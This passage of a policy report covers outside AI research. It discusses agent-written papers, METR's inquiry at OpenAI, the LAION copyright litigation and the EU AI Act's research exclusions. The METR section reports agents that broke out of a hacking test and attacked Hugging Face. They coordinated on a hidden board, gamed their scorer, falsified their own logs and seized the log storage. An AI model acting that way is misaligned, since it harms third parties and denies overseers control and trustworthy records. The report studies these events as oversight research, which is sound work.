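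The core team works mostly at Princeton University. Their co-authors are at the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford, Georgetown, Johns Hopkins, the University of Toronto, the University of California and a few smaller organisations. None of the 24 lists a frontier AI company as an employer.

They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the characters that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tables is given unfamiliar data. The answers weren't on the web, so a model couldn't look them up or reproduce them from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in API credits and rented graphics chips to write a paper on each question. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

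They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups, running hundreds of experiments and assembling complete papers. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' scientific judgment was much worse than their engineering. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

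Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges weren't neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. They had also co-authored the study, and a member of the core team had co-written one of the unpublished papers. But bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

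Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so their results are best read as a mid-2026 measurement. They have published the reviews and much of the agents' work, and other groups could run a similar test without asking a company for records. But this method cannot show how much research AI systems already do inside the companies, or whether unreleased models do it better.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

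Outsiders can learn a lot from a company's internal records, as one incident showed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-hacking tasks when some of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

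The investigators saw two main sets of records that no outside researcher could have obtained through an API. One was a copy of a hidden message board the agents had set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including the private reasoning they wrote before acting. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

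They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. About 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

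The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that the scoring program would accept. They didn't submit those answers because they believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Only someone who could read the agents' reasoning and ask OpenAI about the test would have discovered this misunderstanding.

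### The terms of the inquiry

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI proposed one of the questions, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

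METR writes that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Any group that depends on voluntary access faces the same pressure, however honest its staff are, because companies might not invite a harsher investigator back.

OpenAI cooperated in other ways. It first provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, which led the investigators to expand and revise the report. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have had to rely on evidence the company had chosen.

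### What METR could not check

The biggest gap concerns training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate with one another in some situations, which might explain why they followed requests from the message board. METR couldn't investigate this because the agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen. The agreement also excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

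METR had wanted a broader inquiry. It had called for investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The investigators also couldn't query the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could repeat the events under slightly different conditions to find out what caused them.

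METR estimates that its records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had tried to falsify the logs of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. The ones METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained control of the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, but it can't rule this out.

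Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, search and summarise them. METR caught the model making mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data, and found that it tended to accept the attackers' view of events. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. An independent inquiry would ideally use a model from another developer, or an open-weight model that the investigators run themselves, though a weaker model might miss more.

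Kirgis and colleagues chose their own question and could publish without a company's approval, but they saw only what the models did in their own tests. METR saw how an unreleased model had behaved inside OpenAI, but had to accept limits on what it could ask and quote. Neither could examine how training had shaped the models. Researchers could study that without permission on a fully open model, but the open models that nonprofits and universities have built may be too weak to organise anything like the July attack.

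Some critics want the law to set the terms of outside investigations. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive conditions and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader suggested compulsory investigations of serious AI incidents, modeled on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Investigators with that authority could follow the evidence into a company's training records without worrying about losing future access.

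## LAION and Stable Diffusion: research data in commercial products

Companies also depend on outside researchers, whose published work they can build into products. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, a model released in August 2022 that makes images from written descriptions. Researchers in Munich and at the company Runway developed it using a dataset from LAION, a German nonprofit. Another company, Stability AI, supplied the computing power and sold services built on the model. Critics say this arrangement let Stability benefit from freedoms the law reserves for research. A photographer's lawsuit against LAION has reached Germany's highest civil court.

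### How LAION built its dataset

LAION began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who met online, among them Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg. OpenAI had kept the training data for its image models private, and the volunteers wanted to give everyone a similar dataset. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes their largest dataset, which has 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

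The dataset contains links to images, not the images themselves. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, sets out how LAION made it:

1. LAION took image links and descriptions from an existing American dataset.
2. It downloaded each image.
3. Software checked whether the description matched the image, and LAION dropped the pairs that matched badly.
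4. For the rest, LAION published the link, the description and some other details.

LAION had to copy images only in the second step. Anyone who trains a model on the dataset has to download the images again, which matters for deciding who is legally responsible for which copies.

LAION released the dataset in March 2022, recommending it for research and advising against using it for finished industrial products. Stable Diffusion came out five months later.

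### Who paid for what

Stable Diffusion uses a method called latent diffusion. One program compresses each training image into a much smaller set of numbers. The developers add random noise to these numbers and train a model to remove it, with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step according to the user's description. The first program then expands the result into a full image. Working on compressed images greatly reduces the computing needed.

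Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and colleagues published this method in December 2021. Most of the team worked at universities, but Patrick Esser worked at Runway. The team had already trained a version on an earlier LAION dataset. Part of the funding was public and came from a German federal ministry and the German Research Foundation.

| When | Who paid or supplied computing | What for |
|---|---|---|
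| By December 2021 | German federal ministry and German Research Foundation | Research on latent diffusion |
| 2021–2022 | Hugging Face and Stability AI | LAION's dataset |
| 2022 | Stability AI | Computing to train Stable Diffusion |
| From August 2022 | Users of DreamStudio, Stability's image service | Images made with the model |
| October 2022 | Investors, $101 million | Stability AI |

Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had offered LAION computing power early on. Schuhmann valued this first help at $9,000 or $10,000. Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which Mostaque said would cost $600,000 at market price. That was 30 times as many hours as David Baker's award from NAIRR. The Munich group thanked Stability for a "generous compute donation".

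Stability hired Rombach and, according to Bloomberg, two researchers from LAION. But it didn't fully control the model. In October 2022, Runway released a new version on its own. Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down and then withdrew the request. Runway's chief executive replied that researchers at Runway and in Munich had developed the model, and thanked Stability for the computing power.

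### The charge of data laundering

In September 2022, the American writer and programmer Andy Baio called such arrangements "data laundering". *AI Data Laundering* describes an "academic-to-commercial pipeline" in which researchers collect huge amounts of other people's work and often release the result under a licence that permits commercial use. Baio's examples included Stability and Meta. Meta had trained a video generator partly on millions of clips that Oxford researchers had collected from the picture agency Shutterstock.

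Baio wrote that leaving data collection and training to noncommercial groups "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". In the same passage, quoted in Nieman Lab's *AI data laundering*, he admitted that nobody yet knew whether training on copyrighted work was illegal. He claimed that a lawsuit is harder to win if a noncommercial group did the collecting and training. This could be true even if nobody had planned the arrangement for that purpose.

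When the photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in LAION's dataset and asked for their removal, LAION replied that it kept only a database of links to public images, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). The reply described the dataset fairly but left out that LAION had needed to download images to make it.

Schuhmann told Bloomberg that Mostaque's help came without conditions, and that he had turned down job offers from companies so that LAION would stay independent. Mostaque presented Stability's spending as a way to make AI available to everyone instead of only a few large companies. These replies address the suspicion that Stability controlled LAION, but not the use of artists' work to train a commercial product without permission or payment.

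### Two exceptions in EU copyright law

Downloading a picture makes a copy, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of works to obtain information such as patterns and trends.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
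| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Whether the owner can opt out | No | Yes |
| How long the copies may be kept | As long as the research needs them, including to check results | As long as the mining needs them |

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive is the research exception for text and data mining, and Article 4 is the general exception. Germany implemented them in Sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act, respectively, as Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg* explains. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for research.

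The directive defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body whose main purpose is research, or education that includes research. The body must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It loses this status if a company with "decisive influence" over it can get preferential access to its results. According to the directive's introduction, the company must have structural control of the body, for instance as a shareholder or member. The introduction also allows research organisations to work with companies and use their technology.

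This test would catch a company that set up a nonprofit, controlled its board and received its data first, but it is much less suited to a sponsor. A company that lends a small nonprofit most of the chips it uses can have a lot of influence without owning shares or having a vote. If the nonprofit publishes everything for everyone at once, the sponsor gets no preferential access in the legal sense, even though a company with hundreds of chips can do far more with billions of image links than a photographer or a small university can.

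### What the Hamburg courts decided

Kneschke sued LAION over a single photograph, which he had put online through a picture agency whose website banned automated access. LAION downloaded the agency's preview image in the second half of 2021. It argued that the download was a temporary copy, that it qualified as text and data mining, and that Kneschke had implicitly agreed to it, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*.

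The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. *German Court finds LAION's copying of images non-infringing* (Brüß, 2024) describes the ruling as the first European decision on Articles 3 and 4. The judges rejected the argument about temporary copies but accepted that LAION was doing research. They treated LAION as noncommercial because it gave the dataset away. They also held that Kneschke hadn't shown that a company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results. They considered it irrelevant that some LAION members also worked for AI companies.

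Kneschke lost again at the Higher Regional Court on 10 December 2025, this time under both exceptions. According to CEPIC's summary, the judges held that checking whether a caption fits an image counts as mining under the general exception, so they didn't have to decide whether training a model does. They also held that LAION was not bound by the agency's ban, because an opt-out for online works must be machine-readable and Kneschke hadn't shown that a sentence in ordinary English qualified in 2021. The lower court had suggested that such a sentence might be enough, since software can now understand ordinary language.

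The court classed LAION's work in creating the dataset as applied research under the research exception, because LAION had used a methodical process that others could check and that would help produce knowledge later. Companies could also use the dataset, but the judges saw this as a normal result of releasing it openly.

AG Bildkunst, a group representing image creators, called the ruling a guide to getting around copyright. photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) relays the group's complaint that the court counted later use by AI companies as applied research, which would erase the legal line between research and business. According to CEPIC's summary, however, the court counted only LAION's own work as applied research. The ruling does let a nonprofit prepare data for companies, but if that summary is accurate, a company that downloads the same images to train a product still needs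 its own legal basis for copying them.

The ruling also suggests that the download's legality didn't depend on LAION's nonprofit status. If the general exception applied, Stability could have downloaded the same photograph and made the same comparison itself. The research exception would matter for a picture with a valid machine-readable opt-out, which a nonprofit could copy and a company couldn't. Such opt-outs have become more common since 2021, and the Apertus team removed 8 percent of its English text because of them. A company therefore has more to gain from a friendly research organisation now than Stability did.

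### The case at Germany's highest civil court

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said the case concerned only the making of the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained a model on it. *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP news agency report carried by Unternehmen-Heute, describes the argument over what counts as mining. Kneschke's lawyer said mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one image with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook case of mining because it produced information about whether the image and caption matched.

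Koch explained that the judges must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Six days later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the German court as about to refer questions on mining, opt-outs and the research exemption. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the German court's decision. The decision could be a referral instead of a final ruling, in which case Kneschke and LAION will have to wait for the EU court's answer.

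The EU court is already considering a related case, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, but examines them anyway and concludes that training involves copying. It also finds that applying the mining exception wouldn't interfere with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably harm their owners. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but if the judges agreed, companies could often rely on Article 4 for training, and would need a research organisation's help mainly with works whose owners had opted out.

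### What Stanford found in the dataset

Because LAION had published its dataset, outsiders could search it for harmful material. In October 2021, before that dataset's release, a study by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe found pornography and racist and sexist content in LAION's earlier, smaller dataset.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Researchers can't lawfully collect such images to study them, so he worked indirectly:

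1. He used LAION's own safety scores to pick out the images most likely to be sexual.
2. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
3. He searched the dataset for other pictures similar to the confirmed matches.
4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked many of the results.

Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. That is about one suspected entry per 1.8 million pairs, so a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working by then and PhotoDNA can only recognise images that someone has already reported.

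LAION withdrew its datasets as the findings came out. In August 2024, it published Re-LAION-5B, a version with about 5.5 billion pairs, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and Stanford. Human Rights Watch had meanwhile found that the original dataset linked to 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some of whom could be identified from the caption or link.

OpenAI never published the training data for its rival image generator, DALL-E 2, so nobody outside the company could have examined it. OpenAI filtered the data, so it may have been cleaner than LAION's, but the public had only the company's account of that.

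Openness also had drawbacks here. A public list of links could lead criminals to the same images, and LAION couldn't retrieve copies of the list that people had already downloaded. The check came 21 months after the dataset's release, when millions of people had already used Stable Diffusion. Stability said that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset and had added safeguards. But cleaning the dataset did not change the older models, which people were using to make abuse images. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, about two years after the model's release, but other copies stayed in circulation.

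LAION could have run most of Thiel's search before publishing, with help from the same child-protection groups. This would have kept much of the benefit of openness and avoided part of the harm.

### How far the charge of exploitation holds up

Stability gained from work others had done as research. It provided computing power to a nonprofit and a university group, sold access to the resulting model within months and raised $101 million soon afterwards. The people whose pictures trained the model received nothing. If exploitation means profiting from research freedoms without sharing the gains, this episode is a good example.

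Stable Diffusion is a weaker example of escaping legal responsibility. LAION's exemption covers the copies LAION made to build the dataset. The model's documentation says it was trained on Amazon's servers in the eastern United States, where EU exceptions may not apply.

Courts have so far decided cases against AI companies on other grounds. In November 2025, the High Court of England and Wales found that Stable Diffusion's weights didn't contain copies of Getty Images' photographs, according to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any of it happened in Britain. A Munich court ruled the same month that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. That reasoning would presumably apply to a company's model whether the company or a nonprofit had collected the data.

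There is little evidence that anyone planned to use LAION as a legal shield. Such a plan would be regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule than the one meant for it. The Munich group had published its method and trained a model on LAION's data before Stability donated the computing for Stable Diffusion, which makes such a plan less likely. LAION also gave its data to Stability's competitors, which a company seeking a private advantage would be unlikely to fund. Google used some of the data to train its own image generator, Imagen.

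Still, Stability may have noticed the legal advantage later and chosen its partners accordingly. Its contracts, emails and legal advice could show whether it did, but none of these has come out in Kneschke's case, where Stability isn't a party.

Motives are hard to prove, so lawmakers who want to prevent such arrangements would do better to look at who uses the results. They could deny the research exemption to any project whose results companies can use. But this would penalize open release, and Thiel could examine the dataset only because it was openly released. A research-only licence would keep the data public but would be hard to enforce when companies don't disclose what they train on.

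A better rule would keep LAION's exemption and require a company to check the opt-outs again before it trains on research data. This is practical for a dataset of links, because the company has to visit every address anyway. It wouldn't work when researchers hand over a finished model, as the developers of Stable Diffusion did. A company can sell access to such a model without copying any pictures, and an owner who opts out after training can't remove a picture's influence from the weights.

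## The European AI Act's exclusions for research

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI built and used only for scientific research. It also excludes the work of developing AI before it reaches the market or its users. These exclusions are separate from the copyright exceptions that protected LAION. Some critics warn that companies will call their work research to avoid the Act, while others warn that academics lose their protection as soon as they publish a model.

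### What the Act regulates

Most duties under the Act fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI model or system and supplies it under its own name. A system is a model combined with other parts, such as a user interface. The duties depend on the risk:

- The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring.
- It puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the training data and keep the system accurate and secure.
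- It puts lighter duties on general-purpose models, with extra ones above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.
- It requires chatbots and some other systems to be open about being AI. Most remaining systems face few duties or none.

A research project can therefore fall outside both exclusions and still owe very little.

A provider's duties begin when it places a system or general-purpose model on the market or puts a system into service. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), an online copy of the law, defines both terms. Placing on the market means making a system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, or starting to use it oneself, in the EU and for its intended purpose. For example, a hospital puts a system into service when its doctors begin diagnosing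 patients with it.

### What the two exclusions cover

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. A university could rely on this exclusion for a program that analyses cancer images in a laboratory, as long as nobody uses the program to treat patients.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model is on the market or in service. The exclusion applies to companies developing commercial products as well as to universities. It has one exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

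Both quotations come from the 2024 Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended Article 2, so anyone who needs the exact wording should check the current text.

Unlike the EU's copyright exception for research organisations, neither exclusion depends on what kind of institution does the research. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis write in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (2026) that an organisation's public status may be a useful sign, but the deciding factor is whether it carries out the activity only for scientific research.

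### Four combinations of purpose

Article 2(6) sets one condition on why people developed the AI and another on why they use it. Meszaros and colleagues examine the combinations of these purposes.

| Purpose of development | Purpose of use | Does Article 2(6) exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only research | Only research | Yes |
| Only research | Something else | No |
| Something else | Only research | Unclear: no on the wording, but the result seems illogical |
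| Something else | Something else | No |

A company might develop a system to diagnose lung cancer and sell it to a university that uses it only for research. Meszaros and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's research exclusion wouldn't apply, because the company didn't develop the system for research. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* also advises staff that the exclusion doesn't cover tools already on the market.

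Recital 25, a non-binding introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act, supports this reading. Its text on the AI Act Explorer website confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when used for research.

This is less harsh than it sounds, because the company owes most of the duties for its product whether or not a university buys a copy.

The exclusion is harder to apply when a team starts building a tool to detect skin cancer in patients but decides halfway through to finish it purely for research. Meszaros and colleagues are unsure whether research must be the system's "sole purpose" from the first day of the project. If so, the team would lose the exclusion because of a plan it abandoned. Even then, it might have few obligations, because whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, and a program for studying archived images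 may not qualify.

The second row gives the result but leaves open whether a university that builds a model for research and later finds a commercial use for it has broken the Act during the research. Recital 25 suggests it has not, because the duty to comply arises when the product reaches the market or its users. But a provider of a high-risk system must then document how it chose and prepared the training data, so a team that kept poor records may have to reconstruct them or start again.

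### When testing leaves the laboratory

The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For example, a hospital might try out a diagnostic system for six months. It would need approval from the authorities and the patients' consent.

The Act doesn't define "real-world conditions" themselves. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a device that records conversations between doctors and patients in a hospital room and sends them to a laboratory, where the developers test the system's predictions without showing them to the doctors. If they are testing how well the system diagnoses people, this is probably real-world testing, even though the doctors never see the results. If they are only checking the microphone or the data connection, the exclusion in Article 2(8) may still apply.

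They also describe ways a developer might try to get around the limit. It could split a diagnostic platform into three systems and get approval to test the one that prepares the images, while officially keeping the two that make the diagnoses in the laboratory. It could feed live data into what it calls a simulation. A Belgian company could also train a model and hire an Indian company to test it on patients in India.

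Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes would probably fail, because the Act applies to any system that affects people in the EU. This argument is weaker for the third scheme than for the first two, because the patients are in India. The Act may not protect them, although the company would still have to comply before selling the system in Europe.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had intended them to break out, so it is hard to call the attack a test "for its intended purpose". A company in that position could argue that everything happened during testing that the Act excludes. Laws against computer intrusion would still apply, but they don't require anyone to assess the risks of a test beforehand.

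### Whether companies could pass off products as research

Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, raised the worry about companies while the Act was still a draft, in a 2023 paper whose title asks whether the research exemption is a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage. *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of her talk on the paper, summarises her starting point, which is that the draft failed to account for research involving many public and private organisations. When a university and a company share a project, the university may be doing pure science while the company hopes for a product. The partners then have a reason to describe the whole project as science.

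The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no research exclusion. In December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed an exclusion much like Article 2(6) and a broader one for any research and development activity on AI systems, with no time limit. The final Act narrowed the broader exclusion, which now ends when a system is placed on the market or first used and doesn't cover real-world testing. But the legislators didn't define scientific research, write rules for joint projects or require those who claim the exclusion to publish their results.

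*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies could obey the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add 17 percent to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Companies therefore have reason to look for legal ways to avoid the Act's duties.

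They sort the possible tactics by how much of the Act a company would escape:

| Aim | Example |
|---|---|
| Stay outside the Act's scope | Run the AI abroad and have a person there make the final decision about people in the EU |
| Qualify for an exemption | Organise product work as research, or release a model as open source in a form few can use |
| Fall into a lighter category | Present a system for schools, which would be high-risk, as a general-purpose model |

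Yew and colleagues describe three tactics for exploiting the research exemption. A company could claim the exemption and publish nothing useful. It could use research jobs to keep talented people away from competitors and gather patents, then pay for compliance once the competition had gone. Or it could let research data and models "leak" into its products and avoid asking how they got there. They compare these tactics to Japan's whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

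The leak is the most serious of the three tactics. It resembles Andy Baio's charge of data laundering, and regulators will find it hard to detect if the same team does research and builds products. The other two tactics make a weaker case against the Act. Secretive research and hoarded talent may harm competition, but companies did both before the Act existed, and a rule about dangerous products is poorly suited to stopping either. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that they had little evidence of companies avoiding the Act in practice, because it was so new.

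The comparison with whaling is also limited, because the whaling exemption let Japan kill the whale, while Article 2(8) covers developing a chatbot but not selling it. For anything that customers will eventually use, the exclusions mostly postpone the duties.

### Models that a company uses only itself

Companies may never offer some of their most capable models to customers. They can use an unreleased model for their own coding and experiments, and might call all of this research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) examines whether the Act applies in such cases. Apollo Research studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.

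The question is open. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but the EU's Act doesn't mention the subject so directly. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, gives four ways in which it could apply:

1. The developer puts a system into service by starting to use it in the EU.
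2. The developer makes the system available in a business setting, which could include its own business.
3. Staff in the EU use the system, which makes their employer a "deployer" under the Act.
4. The system runs abroad, but people in the EU use what it produces.

All four concern systems. The definition of putting into service doesn't mention general-purpose models, so a company could argue that its duties for the model itself never begin. Apollo Research replies that a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, and that adding these turns it into a system. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into a system that is in service.

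The same recital contains a counterargument, because it exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Apollo's conclusion is therefore more convincing for the largest models than for small ones.

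Even if the Act otherwise applies, a company might claim an exclusion on the grounds that it uses its model only for research. Apollo Research reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as ending once a model is deployed, whether internally or externally. That leaves Article 2(6), which Apollo considers narrow. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and Apollo interprets this distinction using REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and on a laboratory scale, and doesn't aim to develop a product.

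By this standard, Article 2(6) would cover a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave so they could study it, but not an agent that helps write a company's next commercial model, even if the people doing the work consider it scientific.

The comparison with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, helps clarify the purpose of exempt research but not its scale, because REACH limits scientific research to one tonne of a substance a year and the AI Act sets no equivalent limit on computing. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might decide differently and include research as large as that at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

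A regulator would also have to find out what a company does with a model that outsiders can't see. METR learned how OpenAI's unreleased agents had behaved only because OpenAI invited it in.

### Whether publishing a model ends the protection

Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding, of the University of Tübingen, have the opposite worry. In 2025 they published *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, and a later version appeared at ICML, a leading conference on machine learning. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue as follows:

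1. Article 2(6) covers AI that people develop and put into service for research. It doesn't mention placing AI on the market.
2. Researchers routinely post models on sites such as Hugging Face, and major conferences encourage them to.
3. Posting a model lets anyone in the EU download it, which can amount to placing it on the market even if it's free.
4. Researchers who publish may therefore become providers, with the same duties as Google or Meta.

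Article 2(8) wouldn't help them, because it ends when the model reaches the market.

The argument's first step is open to question because Article 2(6) excludes the model itself, not just one way of supplying it. Meszaros and colleagues accordingly treat a system as exempt if its developers place it on the market solely for research. But a university that posts weights for anyone to download will struggle to show that research is the weights' sole purpose, so this objection is strongest for models with restricted access.

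A university could argue that giving away a model isn't a commercial activity. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules calls for a case-by-case assessment of how regularly someone supplies goods, what they supply and why. Nonprofits can engage in commercial activity, but occasional gifts by charities and hobbyists don't count as commercial.

Wernick and Meding argue for a broad reading of "commercial" that includes professional work at universities. Otherwise, they say, public bodies would fall outside the Act, although it clearly names them among possible providers. This doesn't quite follow, because a police force that starts using its own AI system puts it into service, which doesn't require commercial activity. The Act could therefore cover the police without covering a doctoral student who uploads a model.

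Even so, a researcher can't safely rely on this reply, especially in a project with a company. The consequences also vary a lot with what the researcher publishes. Someone who adds a web page where visitors can try out a model has probably turned it into a system. If that system assesses job applicants, for example, it may be high-risk, and the duties would be far beyond what most university groups can manage. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, point out that small research centres often have no compliance staff.

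Wernick and Meding suggest three precautions, each with a weakness. Researchers could publish only the model, without an interface, since the high-risk rules apply to systems, but separate duties apply to general-purpose models. They could also state that the model is for research only, or use a licence that forbids dangerous uses.

Disclaimers may have little legal effect. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take the position that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. It would be fair to apply this to a company that labelled its product "research only" while promoting it to hospitals. A university that publishes a model with a paper and doesn't promote it has a better case, because the Act also takes a provider's documents and statements into account.

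### The separate rules for open-source AI

The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems, whether or not they come from research, unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules for chatbots and similar systems.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives only the first two requirements for open-source models, and waives neither for those with systemic risk.

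The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set conditions for this relief. According to Digital4Planet, developers must publish the weights and architecture, and can't charge for access or limit the licence to noncommercial use.

A research-only licence supports a university's claim that its model is purely for science, but it means losing the open-source relief. If a regulator then rejects the claim, the university must meet all four duties instead of two. A permissive licence weakens the claim but keeps the relief, and will usually be the safer choice.

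### One model, from training to sale

Suppose a university and a company in the EU train a language model with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. They post the weights under a permissive licence, and a year later the company sells a fine-tuned version.

Neither partner has any obligations under the AI Act during training, because Article 2(8) covers them both. Article 2(6) probably wouldn't cover them both, since the company hopes to develop a product. Copyright and data protection law still apply.

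**Posting the weights.** The Commission's guidelines presume that a language model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP. By the rule of thumb, this one took:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

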